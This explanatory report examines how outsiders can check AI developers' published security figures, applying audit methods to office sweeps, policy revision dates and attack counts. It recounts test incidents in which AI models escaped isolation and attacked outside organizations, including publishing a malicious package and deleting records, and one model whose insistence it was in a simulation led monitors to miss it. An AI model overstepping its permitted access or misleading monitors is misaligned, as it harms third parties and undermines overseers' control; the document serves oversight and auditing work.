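# Verifying the Security Figures That AI Developers Report About Themselves

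## What security figures do AI developers publish, and what does it mean to verify one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish blog posts and technical reports about how they protect their offices, research code and models. Some of these include figures, such as the number of attacks a company stopped or the date it tightened a rule. Nearly all the evidence for such a figure is in the company's own records. Verifying a figure means getting access to those records and testing them, or finding outside evidence that should agree with them.

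AI developers publish three kinds of security figures. A *sweep count* is the number of times a developer searched for signs of compromise, either on its premises (hidden devices, intruders) or in stored records such as test transcripts. A *revision date* is the day a developer changed its written security rules or the safeguards that carry them out. An *attack tally* is the number of hostile attempts a developer reports detecting or blocking.

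For sweeps, the closest real example is Anthropic's 2025 announcement, reported by NBC Los Angeles, that it would search its offices for hidden surveillance devices, but it includes no number. For revisions, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives August 28, 2026 as the date the company restarted a large training run, after new safety and security requirements took effect. For attacks, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, 2026 that matched a pattern for extracting its models' hidden reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

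Developers publish numbers most readily for attacks, though the precision varies considerably. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports a range from OpenAI, which said it acts against "thousands to tens of thousands" of accounts each week. Google described the extraction attempts it had seen only as "frequent", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the company one of the most targeted organizations in the world but gave no number.

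Developers give dates for revisions, but sometimes the date is that of a nearby event. August 28, for example, is the day the training run restarted, and the new requirements came into force at some point before it. Developers tend to describe sweeps of their premises as a practice rather than give a number, as in Anthropic's announcement. The form matters because it determines what could prove the statement wrong. One overlooked record can refute a count of ten sweeps, but no count, however low, clearly refutes "frequent", and a company has kept a promise to sweep its offices if it has done so once.

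### Why outsiders rely on these figures

Customers use such statements to decide whether to hand over their data, and governments use them to decide whether to regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, adds that investors and insurers also need a way to confirm that promised safeguards exist. Few people in any of these groups can check inside the company themselves.

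Security failures can also harm people who never dealt with the developer. The most valuable thing a developer must guard is its *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to strip out its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes a similar argument about a slower route, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another. The second model can acquire dangerous skills, such as hacking, without the restrictions on the original. OpenAI has stated that it does not keep its weights in its employees' shared code repository, as the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 reported in *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026). Customers have no means of checking this claim.

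A test environment can also fail by letting something out, which can harm another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its own models with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

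Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose *frontier AI auditing*, in which third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards.

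### Events, alerts and incidents

A count means little unless the reader knows what the developer counted. Counts are usually drawn from a *log*, a record, generally made automatically, of what a system, a person or an AI agent did and when. Three further terms describe how close a log entry is to being a security problem.

An *event* is anything that the log records. One definition of *event* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "any observable occurrence in a network or system". ITPro's *How to define a security incident* quotes an analyst who gives a firewall blocking a connection attempt and a user sending an email as examples of events. An *alert* is an event that a detector flags. An *incident* is an event that somebody has judged to be a breach of security or of a rule.

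When an AI agent tries during a test to open a web page outside its permitted area, the attempt is logged as an event. If monitoring software flags the log entry, it becomes an alert. If an engineer then reads the transcript and concludes that the agent broke its instructions, the attempt is counted as an incident. A company might log ten million events in a week, receive 500 alerts and confirm three incidents, and it could truthfully put any of these numbers in a press release.

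Organizations also define these terms differently. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020), which collects terms from the US cybersecurity agency, restricts "alert" to notice of a specific attack on an organization's systems. University of Divinity's *Glossary* applies the word to any notification triggered by a deviation from normal behaviour. It reserves "event" for signs of a possible breach or other security-relevant situation, which excludes most of what NIST would count as an event. NIST's *Computer Security Incident* entry gives two definitions, one much broader than the other. The narrower one requires actual or potential jeopardy to a system or its information, or a violation (or imminent threat of violation) of security policy. The broader one covers any anomalous or unexpected event in the life of a system, which would include a server crash.

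Some of the variation in what counts as an incident is deliberate. Miessler's practitioner's guide, *The Difference Between Events, Alerts, and Incidents*, advises teams that face thousands or millions of cases a day or week to adjust their definition. That is a sensible way to manage a workload, but it means that a company's incident count can fall from one year to the next with no change in what happened to the company.

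Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that tens of thousands of security incidents were under investigation at top AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can't judge how serious that is without knowing what counts as an incident. The number may be unremarkable for companies that run very large numbers of AI agents if it includes every time an agent broke an internal rule, but it would be a disaster if each incident were a break-in at an outside organization.

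### Four questions for any count

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether to believe a company's own numbers, and the questions they ask also apply to AI developers' security figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lists several assertions that anyone who publishes an account makes, explicitly or implicitly. *Occurrence* means that the recorded transactions happened, and that they happened during the stated period. *Completeness* means that the account includes everything it should. *Classification* means that each item is under the right heading. Accountants often treat the *period* as a separate question, called "cut-off".

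Each of these can go wrong in its own way for each kind of security figure:

| Question | Sweep count | Revision date | Attack tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: did each item happen? | The count includes a sweep that the team cancelled | The developer announced a rule and never put it into force | A detector mistook an ordinary customer for an attacker |
| Completeness: is anything missing? | The count omits a sweep that found a device | The list of changes omits one that loosened a rule | A known attack never reached the total |
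| Classification: is it in the right category? | A guard's evening round counts as a sweep | A corrected typing error counts as a revision | One person with forty accounts counts as forty attackers |
| Period: is it in the right span of time? | A December sweep appears in the January figure | The date is that of the blog post, weeks after the change | June's attempts swell July's total |

### Testing backward and testing forward

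To test occurrence, the auditor starts from the reported figure and looks for a document, a log entry or a witness to show that each counted item happened. The test for completeness runs in the opposite direction. The auditor starts from evidence created independently of the figure and checks whether the figure includes each item in that evidence.

Neither test can replace the other. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that an auditor who samples only recorded items will never discover the omitted ones, and must sample instead from a source that includes them. In its example, an auditor checking whether a company left sales out of its books samples the shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse should have a matching sale.

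Suppose an AI developer reports ten sweeps of its offices in the first half of a year. An auditor asks for the paperwork and finds ten work orders, each with a date, a building and a signature. These documents support the claim that the sweeps occurred. If there were only nine, the auditor would have to ask why the tenth was missing and whether that sweep took place.

But there was an eleventh sweep, in May, which found a transmitter behind a wall panel. The security team moved the paperwork into an investigation file, and whoever compiled the figure left the sweep out. The auditor's backward test could not have found the omission, because it started from the list of ten sweeps. A larger sample would not have helped, since the auditor had already checked every item on the list. AS 2315 distinguishes this kind of failure, in which the procedure does not suit its purpose, from the risk of drawing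 an unrepresentative sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

A forward test could have succeeded. Suppose an outside contractor carried out the sweeps and sent an invoice for each. The auditor gets the invoices from the contractor and looks for each one in the developer's count. One of the eleven invoices has no match. If the auditor checks *k* invoices at random, the chance of finding the unmatched one is *k*/11, so checking five gives a chance of about 45 percent and checking all eleven is certain to find it. Building entry records or a police report might also have worked.

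A small omission can also matter a lot. Reporting ten sweeps instead of eleven understates the number of sweeps by about 9 percent, but it changes the number of devices found, which most readers would care about more, from one to zero.

### Why completeness is the harder test

aCOWtancy's accountancy course *Payables* distinguishes a test for completeness, in which "you're looking for something that has not been recorded", from a test for existence, which starts from something that is there. The course is about unpaid bills, which a company has a motive to understate. A count of security incidents resembles those bills, while a count of sweeps is closer to sales, which a company is tempted to overstate. A developer could be tempted to overstate or understate its count of attacks, since a high number can suggest either vigilant defenders or a company under heavy attack.

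In ordinary audits, the forward test works because other parties hold matching records. Suppliers keep copies of unpaid bills, and banks keep statements. AS 1105 treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and it requires auditors who use company-produced information to test its completeness or the controls over it. Staff answers to auditors' questions are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

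Security figures often have no outside party to confirm them. If employees carry out the sweeps, for example, there is no contractor's invoice to check. The developer owns the entry records, investigation files and logs, and one department may run them all. An auditor can still compare one set of records with another, which will probably reveal a careless omission but may miss a deliberate one if the person responsible could edit both sets. Brundage and colleagues make a related complaint about published safety evaluations, which is that public information rarely lets a reader determine whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

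Occasionally a security incident creates a public record that the developer does not control. On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room, The Indian Express reported. Arab 48, citing the department's statement, notes that employees found the device behind a television and that the accusation remains unproven. If OpenAI ever publishes a count of devices found in its offices in 2026, anyone could use the court filing to check whether the count includes this one. A match would be mild evidence at best that the count is complete. Under AS 1105, an auditor cannot extend results from specially selected items to the whole population, and a company would find it hardest to omit a device whose discovery led to a public arrest.

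Undetected attacks are a harder problem, because the attacker may have the only record of them. An auditor can establish that a tally includes every attack the developer detected, but the auditor and the developer may both be unable to tell whether it includes every attack that took place.

### A true figure and good security

If a figure passes all four tests, the reader knows that the developer did what it reported, but has learned little about whether the developer is secure. Ten sweeps may have taken place as reported but covered the lobby and not the boardroom. A new rule may be weaker than the one it replaced. A count of attacks can rise because attackers became more active or because detection improved, and it omits undetected attempts. Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI's count of 16,000 extraction requests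 came with no measure of how many succeeded.

Brundage and colleagues therefore ask auditors both to verify what a company claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. An auditor can do the first without doing the second. The hidden recorder at OpenAI shows that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about how good a company's security is. Nobody in The Indian Express' account disputes that the device was there. The company's spokesperson cited its recent actions as proof of a security program "doing its job", but several former employees were not surprised that someone had managed to plant the device. Some of their colleagues had complained of lax controls since before the launch of ChatGPT.

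## What does a count of security sweeps show?

A security sweep is supposed to find things like the recorder behind the television at OpenAI. A reader can learn from a count of sweeps how often people searched, but not where they searched, how well, or what they found. Anthropic has announced plans to sweep its offices. It has also published detailed figures about another kind of sweep, a search of its stored records.

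### Searching a building

Security professionals call a search for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters *technical surveillance countermeasures*, or TSCM. A team normally combines three methods, because each misses something. In a radio search, the team uses a spectrum analyser, a receiver that displays the signals across a range of frequencies, and tries to account for each one. This can find a bug while it is transmitting, but not a recorder that stores sound on a memory card. In an electronic search, the team usually uses a non-linear junction detector, which emits a radio signal and picks up the distinctive echo from semiconductor parts. It can find a device that is switched off, but it also reacts to every legitimate circuit nearby, so it would be of little use behind a television. In a physical search, technicians unscrew socket covers, lift ceiling tiles and look behind the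 furniture.

A sweep by an outside firm should leave a contract, a work order listing the date and rooms, a record of the equipment used, and a report of findings. The contract and work order help an auditor establish that the sweep happened and what it covered. The equipment record shows what the team could have found. The findings matter most to outsiders, but they are also what a company has the most reason to keep private. If a company's own staff do the sweep, the only record may be a calendar entry.

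Anthropic set out its plans for such sweeps in a text dated October 15, 2024. The text is on the page where Anthropic (2026) keeps the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models. Anthropic planned regular TSCM sweeps, some tailored to specific events or threats, and separately planned to "sweep physical premises for intruders". In March 2025, NBC Los Angeles carried a CNBC story that presented the sweeps as new. CNBC later corrected it, and the corrected version, NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, traces the sweeps to the previous October. The news stories combined the two kinds of sweep, and a published count could do the same.

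Anthropic called these plans "non-binding" and said that many of the listed measures were already in place, but it didn't specify whether the sweeps were among them. By March 2025 it had set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, both also on the list, and it confirmed this to CNBC. CNBC's story contains no similar confirmation for the sweeps.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a count since. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives figures for other parts of its security program, including more than 100 new controls and the 5.2 percent of employees in security or related roles. It lists intruders who "place surveillance implants" among the threats the company considered, but its summary of physical security mentions only layered office security, monitoring, guest management and the secure destruction of media.

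There may be a good reason for withholding these details. Anthropic (2026) removes some details from its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections. Someone who knew the schedule of sweeps could remove a device the night before one. Publishing only the previous year's total would reveal much less.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

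Anthropic has been much more forthcoming about a sweep of its records. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had also reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs, each a single attempt by a model at a test, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents, one per organization.

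All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve secret text. They used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.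 In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on July 23, the first day of the search, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. By the time it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

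An auditor who started from outside evidence to test whether Anthropic's count was complete would have found no complaint on file from either of those victims to match against it. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, so the registry probably had a record of it, but nobody would have known to connect that record with an Anthropic test. Anthropic held the main evidence, which was the transcripts.

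The number 141,006 is the size of one sweep, not the number of sweeps. The headline could instead be six runs, three organizations, or 15 systems that installed the package, all from the same review. All of these figures are accurate, but they give quite different impressions.

The findings also changed after July, while the count of three for these cases stayed the same. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to its target. The July account had mentioned only the data it took. In July, Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought this claim had been too strong, and that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

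### The fourth incident

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, older than the other three. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test built by the same partner. The July search had covered only cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, although Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* described it as "company-wide".

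Anthropic did not report the January incident in July because it had not yet found it. Anthropic explained that it had used AI agents to search the transcripts, which it called an "agentic search", because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then scanned them and found the fourth incident.

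This wording implies that the January run was not among the 141,006, though Anthropic did not say so outright. If the run was among them, the failure was one of detection, since the search covered the transcript but did not recognize the break-in. If it was not, the failure was in the *population*, the full set of items the search was meant to cover. The second reading fits better, because Anthropic described scanning the transcripts only after it discovered the gap. It is also worse for an auditor, because someone who carefully reread all 141,006 runs would have confirmed the three incidents but could not have found the fourth.

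Twenty-two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had already raised this weakness in an August 10 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, asking, "on what basis do you assure that no comparable incident remains undiscovered?" Anthropic replied on August 24. In a follow-up letter dated September 2, Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the inquiry, complained that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether there had been more than three incidents, and a week later the public learned of at least one more.

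Even the corrected total of four depends on which cases Anthropic chose to count. It excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Leaving this case out of a review of Anthropic's tests is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know how often Claude has attacked outsiders during testing would need to add it.

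After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

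Anthropic says that the discovery of the fourth incident prompted the larger search, which covered 481 million transcripts. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* could lead readers to think that the search led to the discovery. Finding an unknown case would have been good evidence that the search works. The four cases it found are weaker evidence, because its designers already knew about them and could have adjusted the search until it found them.

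### What "nothing found" can mean

The *detection rate* of a search is the share of real problems that it finds. Without some idea of this rate, a reader can't tell whether a sweep found nothing because the building is clean or because the search was careless. Suppose a boardroom has a 10 percent chance of being bugged before a sweep, and the sweep finds nothing. If the team finds 90 percent of devices, the chance that the room is bugged falls to about 1 percent. If the team finds only 20 percent, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

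More sweeps help only if they don't all fail in the same way. If each of ten sweeps had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a device, together they would find it about 89 percent of the time. But a team that brings only a spectrum analyser will miss a device that never transmits, however many times the team sweeps. Sweeps also can't find a device that is installed after they end, so ten sweeps in January would miss one installed in March.

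Searches of records can have the same kind of repeated failure. Anthropic tested several monitoring tools on three of its known incidents. Monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. They would probably have missed it again on a second run. Claude did flag that incident in the 481-million-transcript search, so the result depends on which automated reviewer a company uses and how the reviewer is set up. A published count of transcripts reviewed doesn't include those details.

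Even a search that covers all 141,006 runs can miss breaches. If it has a 50 percent chance of detecting each breaching run and finds none, as many as four could remain undetected, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the chance is 10 percent, as many as 28 could remain. Both figures assume that the transcripts are complete and genuine, which an auditor would have to check separately.

### Why random samples miss rare events

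An outside auditor would rarely have time to read the transcripts of all 141,006 runs, but could read a random sample. Suppose the auditor rereads 1,000 runs and finds no breach. If a share *p* of all the runs contained a breach, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of the runs contain a breach.

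An auditor who finds no breaches in a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs can rule out a breach rate of about 0.3 percent or more, which is about 420 runs. That is 70 times the six breaching runs that Anthropic found. If only six runs contained breaches, the sample would miss all of them about 96 percent of the time. The 420 figure also assumes that the auditor recognizes every breach in the sample. An auditor who recognizes 80 percent of them could rule out only about 525 or more breaching runs.

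Finding rare cases takes far larger samples. If three runs are bad and the auditor rereads a share *f* of all runs, the chance of missing all three is about (1 − *f*)^3. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires rereading about 63 percent of the runs, or 89,000. The table gives the equivalent figures for other goals, all at 95 percent confidence and assuming the auditor never overlooks a breach in a run they reread.

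| Goal | Share of runs to reread | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at least one of six breaching runs | 39% | 55,400 |
| Meet at least one of three breaching runs | 63% | 89,000 |
| Meet a single breaching run | 95% | 134,000 |
| Find all three of the July incidents | 97.5% | 137,400 |

The last row is the highest because two of the three incidents consisted of one run each, and the auditor would have to find both. At half an hour per transcript, reading even 89,000 runs would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. The most important transcripts may take longer, since the model took nearly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run.

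Random sampling is therefore a good way to check claims about common things, such as whether staff completed the required paperwork for nearly every test, but a poor way to check a claim that there were only three break-ins, or none. An auditor who finds no break-ins in a sample of 1,000 runs has ruled out a widespread failure, and should report the upper bound of 420 runs so that nobody reads the result as zero.

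### Targeted searches and planted cases

A targeted search is more likely to find a breach because it looks for evidence that every breach must leave. Claude could not have attacked an outside company without sending traffic over the internet, so an auditor could use the test machines' network records to identify every run that contacted an outside address, then read those transcripts. If only 2,000 of the 141,006 runs had contacted one, the auditor could feasibly read them all and would find every breach reflected in the network records.

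This approach depends on the filter. The auditor could check the filter by drawing a random sample from the 139,000 discarded runs, but finding no breaches in a sample of 1,000 would again be consistent with more than 400 breaches overall. The auditor's confidence has to come mostly from knowing that the network records are complete and that someone other than the transcript reviewers compiled them. In its July account, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

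An auditor could measure the detection rate itself by planting cases without telling the searchers and counting how many they find. The plants could be realistic transcripts of break-ins mixed in with real transcripts, or dummy transmitters hidden in an office. The number of plants has to be fairly large. A search with a detection rate of only 47 percent would find four out of four about one time in 20, so Anthropic's rediscovery of its four incidents would be weak evidence of a high detection rate even if the test had been blind. A search would have to find all of 59 planted cases to justify 95 percent confidence that its detection rate is at least 95 percent. The plants also have to be as hard to spot as real breaches, or the measured rate will be too high.

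It also matters where the auditor plants fake break-ins. Placing one among the 141,006 transcripts would have tested whether Anthropic's search could recognize it, but would not have exposed the missing set of transcripts. To test for that, the auditor would need to stage a break-in on the testing system itself and check whether its transcript reached the people doing the search.

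## How can an outsider tell when a security protocol was changed?

After a breach, developers often announce that they have changed their rules, as OpenAI did in August 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face. A statement such as "we rewrote our security protocol in August" can refer to any of five dates, of which outsiders can usually confirm only the date of publication.

### The five dates of a revision

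Someone drafts a new rule, someone with authority approves it, and the company publishes it. The rule also has a date when it formally takes effect and a date when the safeguards it requires start working.

| Date | Best evidence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The document's edit history, emails between its authors | The developer |
| Approved | Minutes of a board or committee, a signed decision | The developer |
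| Published | A public version history, copies in web archives | The developer and the archives |
| In force | The effective date in the document, notices to staff | The developer, though it often publishes the date |
| Working in practice | Software change records, configuration snapshots, tests of the running system | The developer and any evaluator it lets in |

An outsider can check a software change record, which shows who altered a system and when, and a configuration snapshot, which is a copy of the system's settings at one moment. Suppose a new rule forbids engineers from copying model weights without a colleague's approval. The change record might show that an engineer turned on an approval step on June 3, and a snapshot from June 4 might confirm that it was on. But the step may not cover an older storage system that also holds weights. To find out, an auditor would have to try copying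 a file from each system without approval.

A company can change a policy weeks before it publishes the change. Anthropic released an updated policy to its own staff in February 2026 on reporting breaches of its safety rules, but didn't post it publicly until March 24. A company can also publish a rule before it can follow it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

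Developers sometimes change their practice without changing the written protocol. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some of the tasks in its tests of model autonomy without amending its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment.

### Anthropic's version history

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are unusually easy to date. The company keeps a public list of versions with their effective dates, starting with September 19, 2023, and has promised to log every future change both there and in a changelog inside the policy. The dates on the list match those on the covers of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic controls both records, so the match can't rule out deception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on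 July 8, 2026.

Version 2.1 took effect on March 31, 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for models that can fully automate entry-level research and one for models that can dramatically accelerate progress. The office sweeps are listed under October 2024, not March 2025, so anyone who checked the list could also have caught CNBC's mistake about them.

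Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective May 14, 2025, changed a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of stricter protections that Anthropic must apply once its models reach certain thresholds. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope, meaning very capable people inside the company whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new one excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without being able to stop a highly skilled employee who steals model weights for money, or a less skilled one who steals them for a foreign government.

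Anthropic called this a minor revision. The obvious criticism is that Anthropic made the standard easier to meet shortly before activating it. A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic had promised more than its protections could deliver and corrected the wording before relying on it. The public dates are consistent with both. Drafts and approval records might show whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because it knew it would otherwise fall short, but Anthropic holds them.

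Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across its deployed models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organization GovAI, considers these documents valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, and it thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how competitors react.

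Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, is also harder to check than the smaller revisions. Anthropic's list includes a *redline*, a copy that marks changes from the previous version, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, possibly because a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable. Without one, readers have to work out for themselves which commitments disappeared. Outside readers still found two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic clarified them in version 3.1 about five weeks later.

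### OpenAI's promise to rewrite its rules

OpenAI's main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards that models need as they become more capable. The current version, *Preparedness Framework v2*, dates from April 15, 2025. On August 18, 2026, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post published the same day, says that the company will "evolve" the framework but gives no date.

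OpenAI had already changed some of its safeguards by then, but not the framework itself, and readers of the news coverage could easily confuse the two. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) mentioned new security protocols, while The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described a rewrite in progress. Someone searching for rules that OpenAI changed on August 18 could also mistake a revised document with that date for the promised rewrite. That document was an earlier version of the Model Spec, which, according to Infobae, added clarifications about teenagers and a section on the model's capabilities and limits.

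The safeguards also took effect at different times for different jobs, in some cases after August 18. OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger isolation for research systems that run code written by models. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. But it had only "started implementing" some of its new security requirements, and many research jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

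OpenAI also promised a technical report on the breach "in the coming weeks" and published a further account of it on August 26. The new framework has taken longer. On September 1, OpenAI judged its Astra model's safeguards sufficient for release under the Preparedness Framework, without mentioning a new version. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, set out initial guidelines for safety documentation during training and said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI described its approach again in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, three months after the announcement, but does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by then.

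Anyone can confirm what OpenAI published and roughly when. Outsiders can't confirm that the new isolation works, or that the monitoring meets OpenAI's aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. They also can't see who approved what. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* said the company would take its review of the breach to the group and the committee, but any minutes would be in the company's own files. Some outside assessors may now be able to see more, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations would begin evaluating its safeguards from inside.

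OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's AI transparency law. The August promise concerned the Preparedness Framework, so a legal duty to publish changes to the official framework might not cover the rewrite.

Even the date of a single decision can be uncertain. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Its August 18 post dated that decision to August 7. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI decided after midnight.

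The date of that decision matters because the 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. After the decision, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI presented this monitoring as an additional requirement, but it could also be described as the existing rule taking effect.

### Comparing the old text with the new

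A new date shows that something changed, but not whether the new rule is weaker than the old one. To find out, a reader needs both texts, and a developer may not keep the old one online. AGORA, an outside archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of OpenAI's first framework. In that version, the preparedness team's duties included managing safety drills and coordinating third-party audits. A reader could check whether the 2025 version includes these duties, then compare the rest of the document in the same way.

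An outsider can also apply the old and new rules to a hypothetical case. If conduct that would have broken the old rule complies with the new one, the rule has become looser in that respect. In a real case from October 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic reasonably argued that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, but the same delay would no longer be a violation.

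Some revisions narrow a document's scope. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion as a risk category, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and quoted the old threshold for critical risk, which covered content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. Either way, a model with that ability would have met the old threshold, and the new framework has no threshold for persuasion.

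A revision can also be stronger in one place and weaker in another. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader compared the two versions and praised the new one for prominently covering the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but complained that its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that they work. When the required confidence isn't stated, a company can comply with fairly weak evidence that its safeguards work.

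Small changes to definitions can also matter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress and said the substance had not changed significantly. But progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could probably become twice as productive well before the rate of progress doubled. A reader who had assumed the threshold was about productivity would now expect it to apply later.

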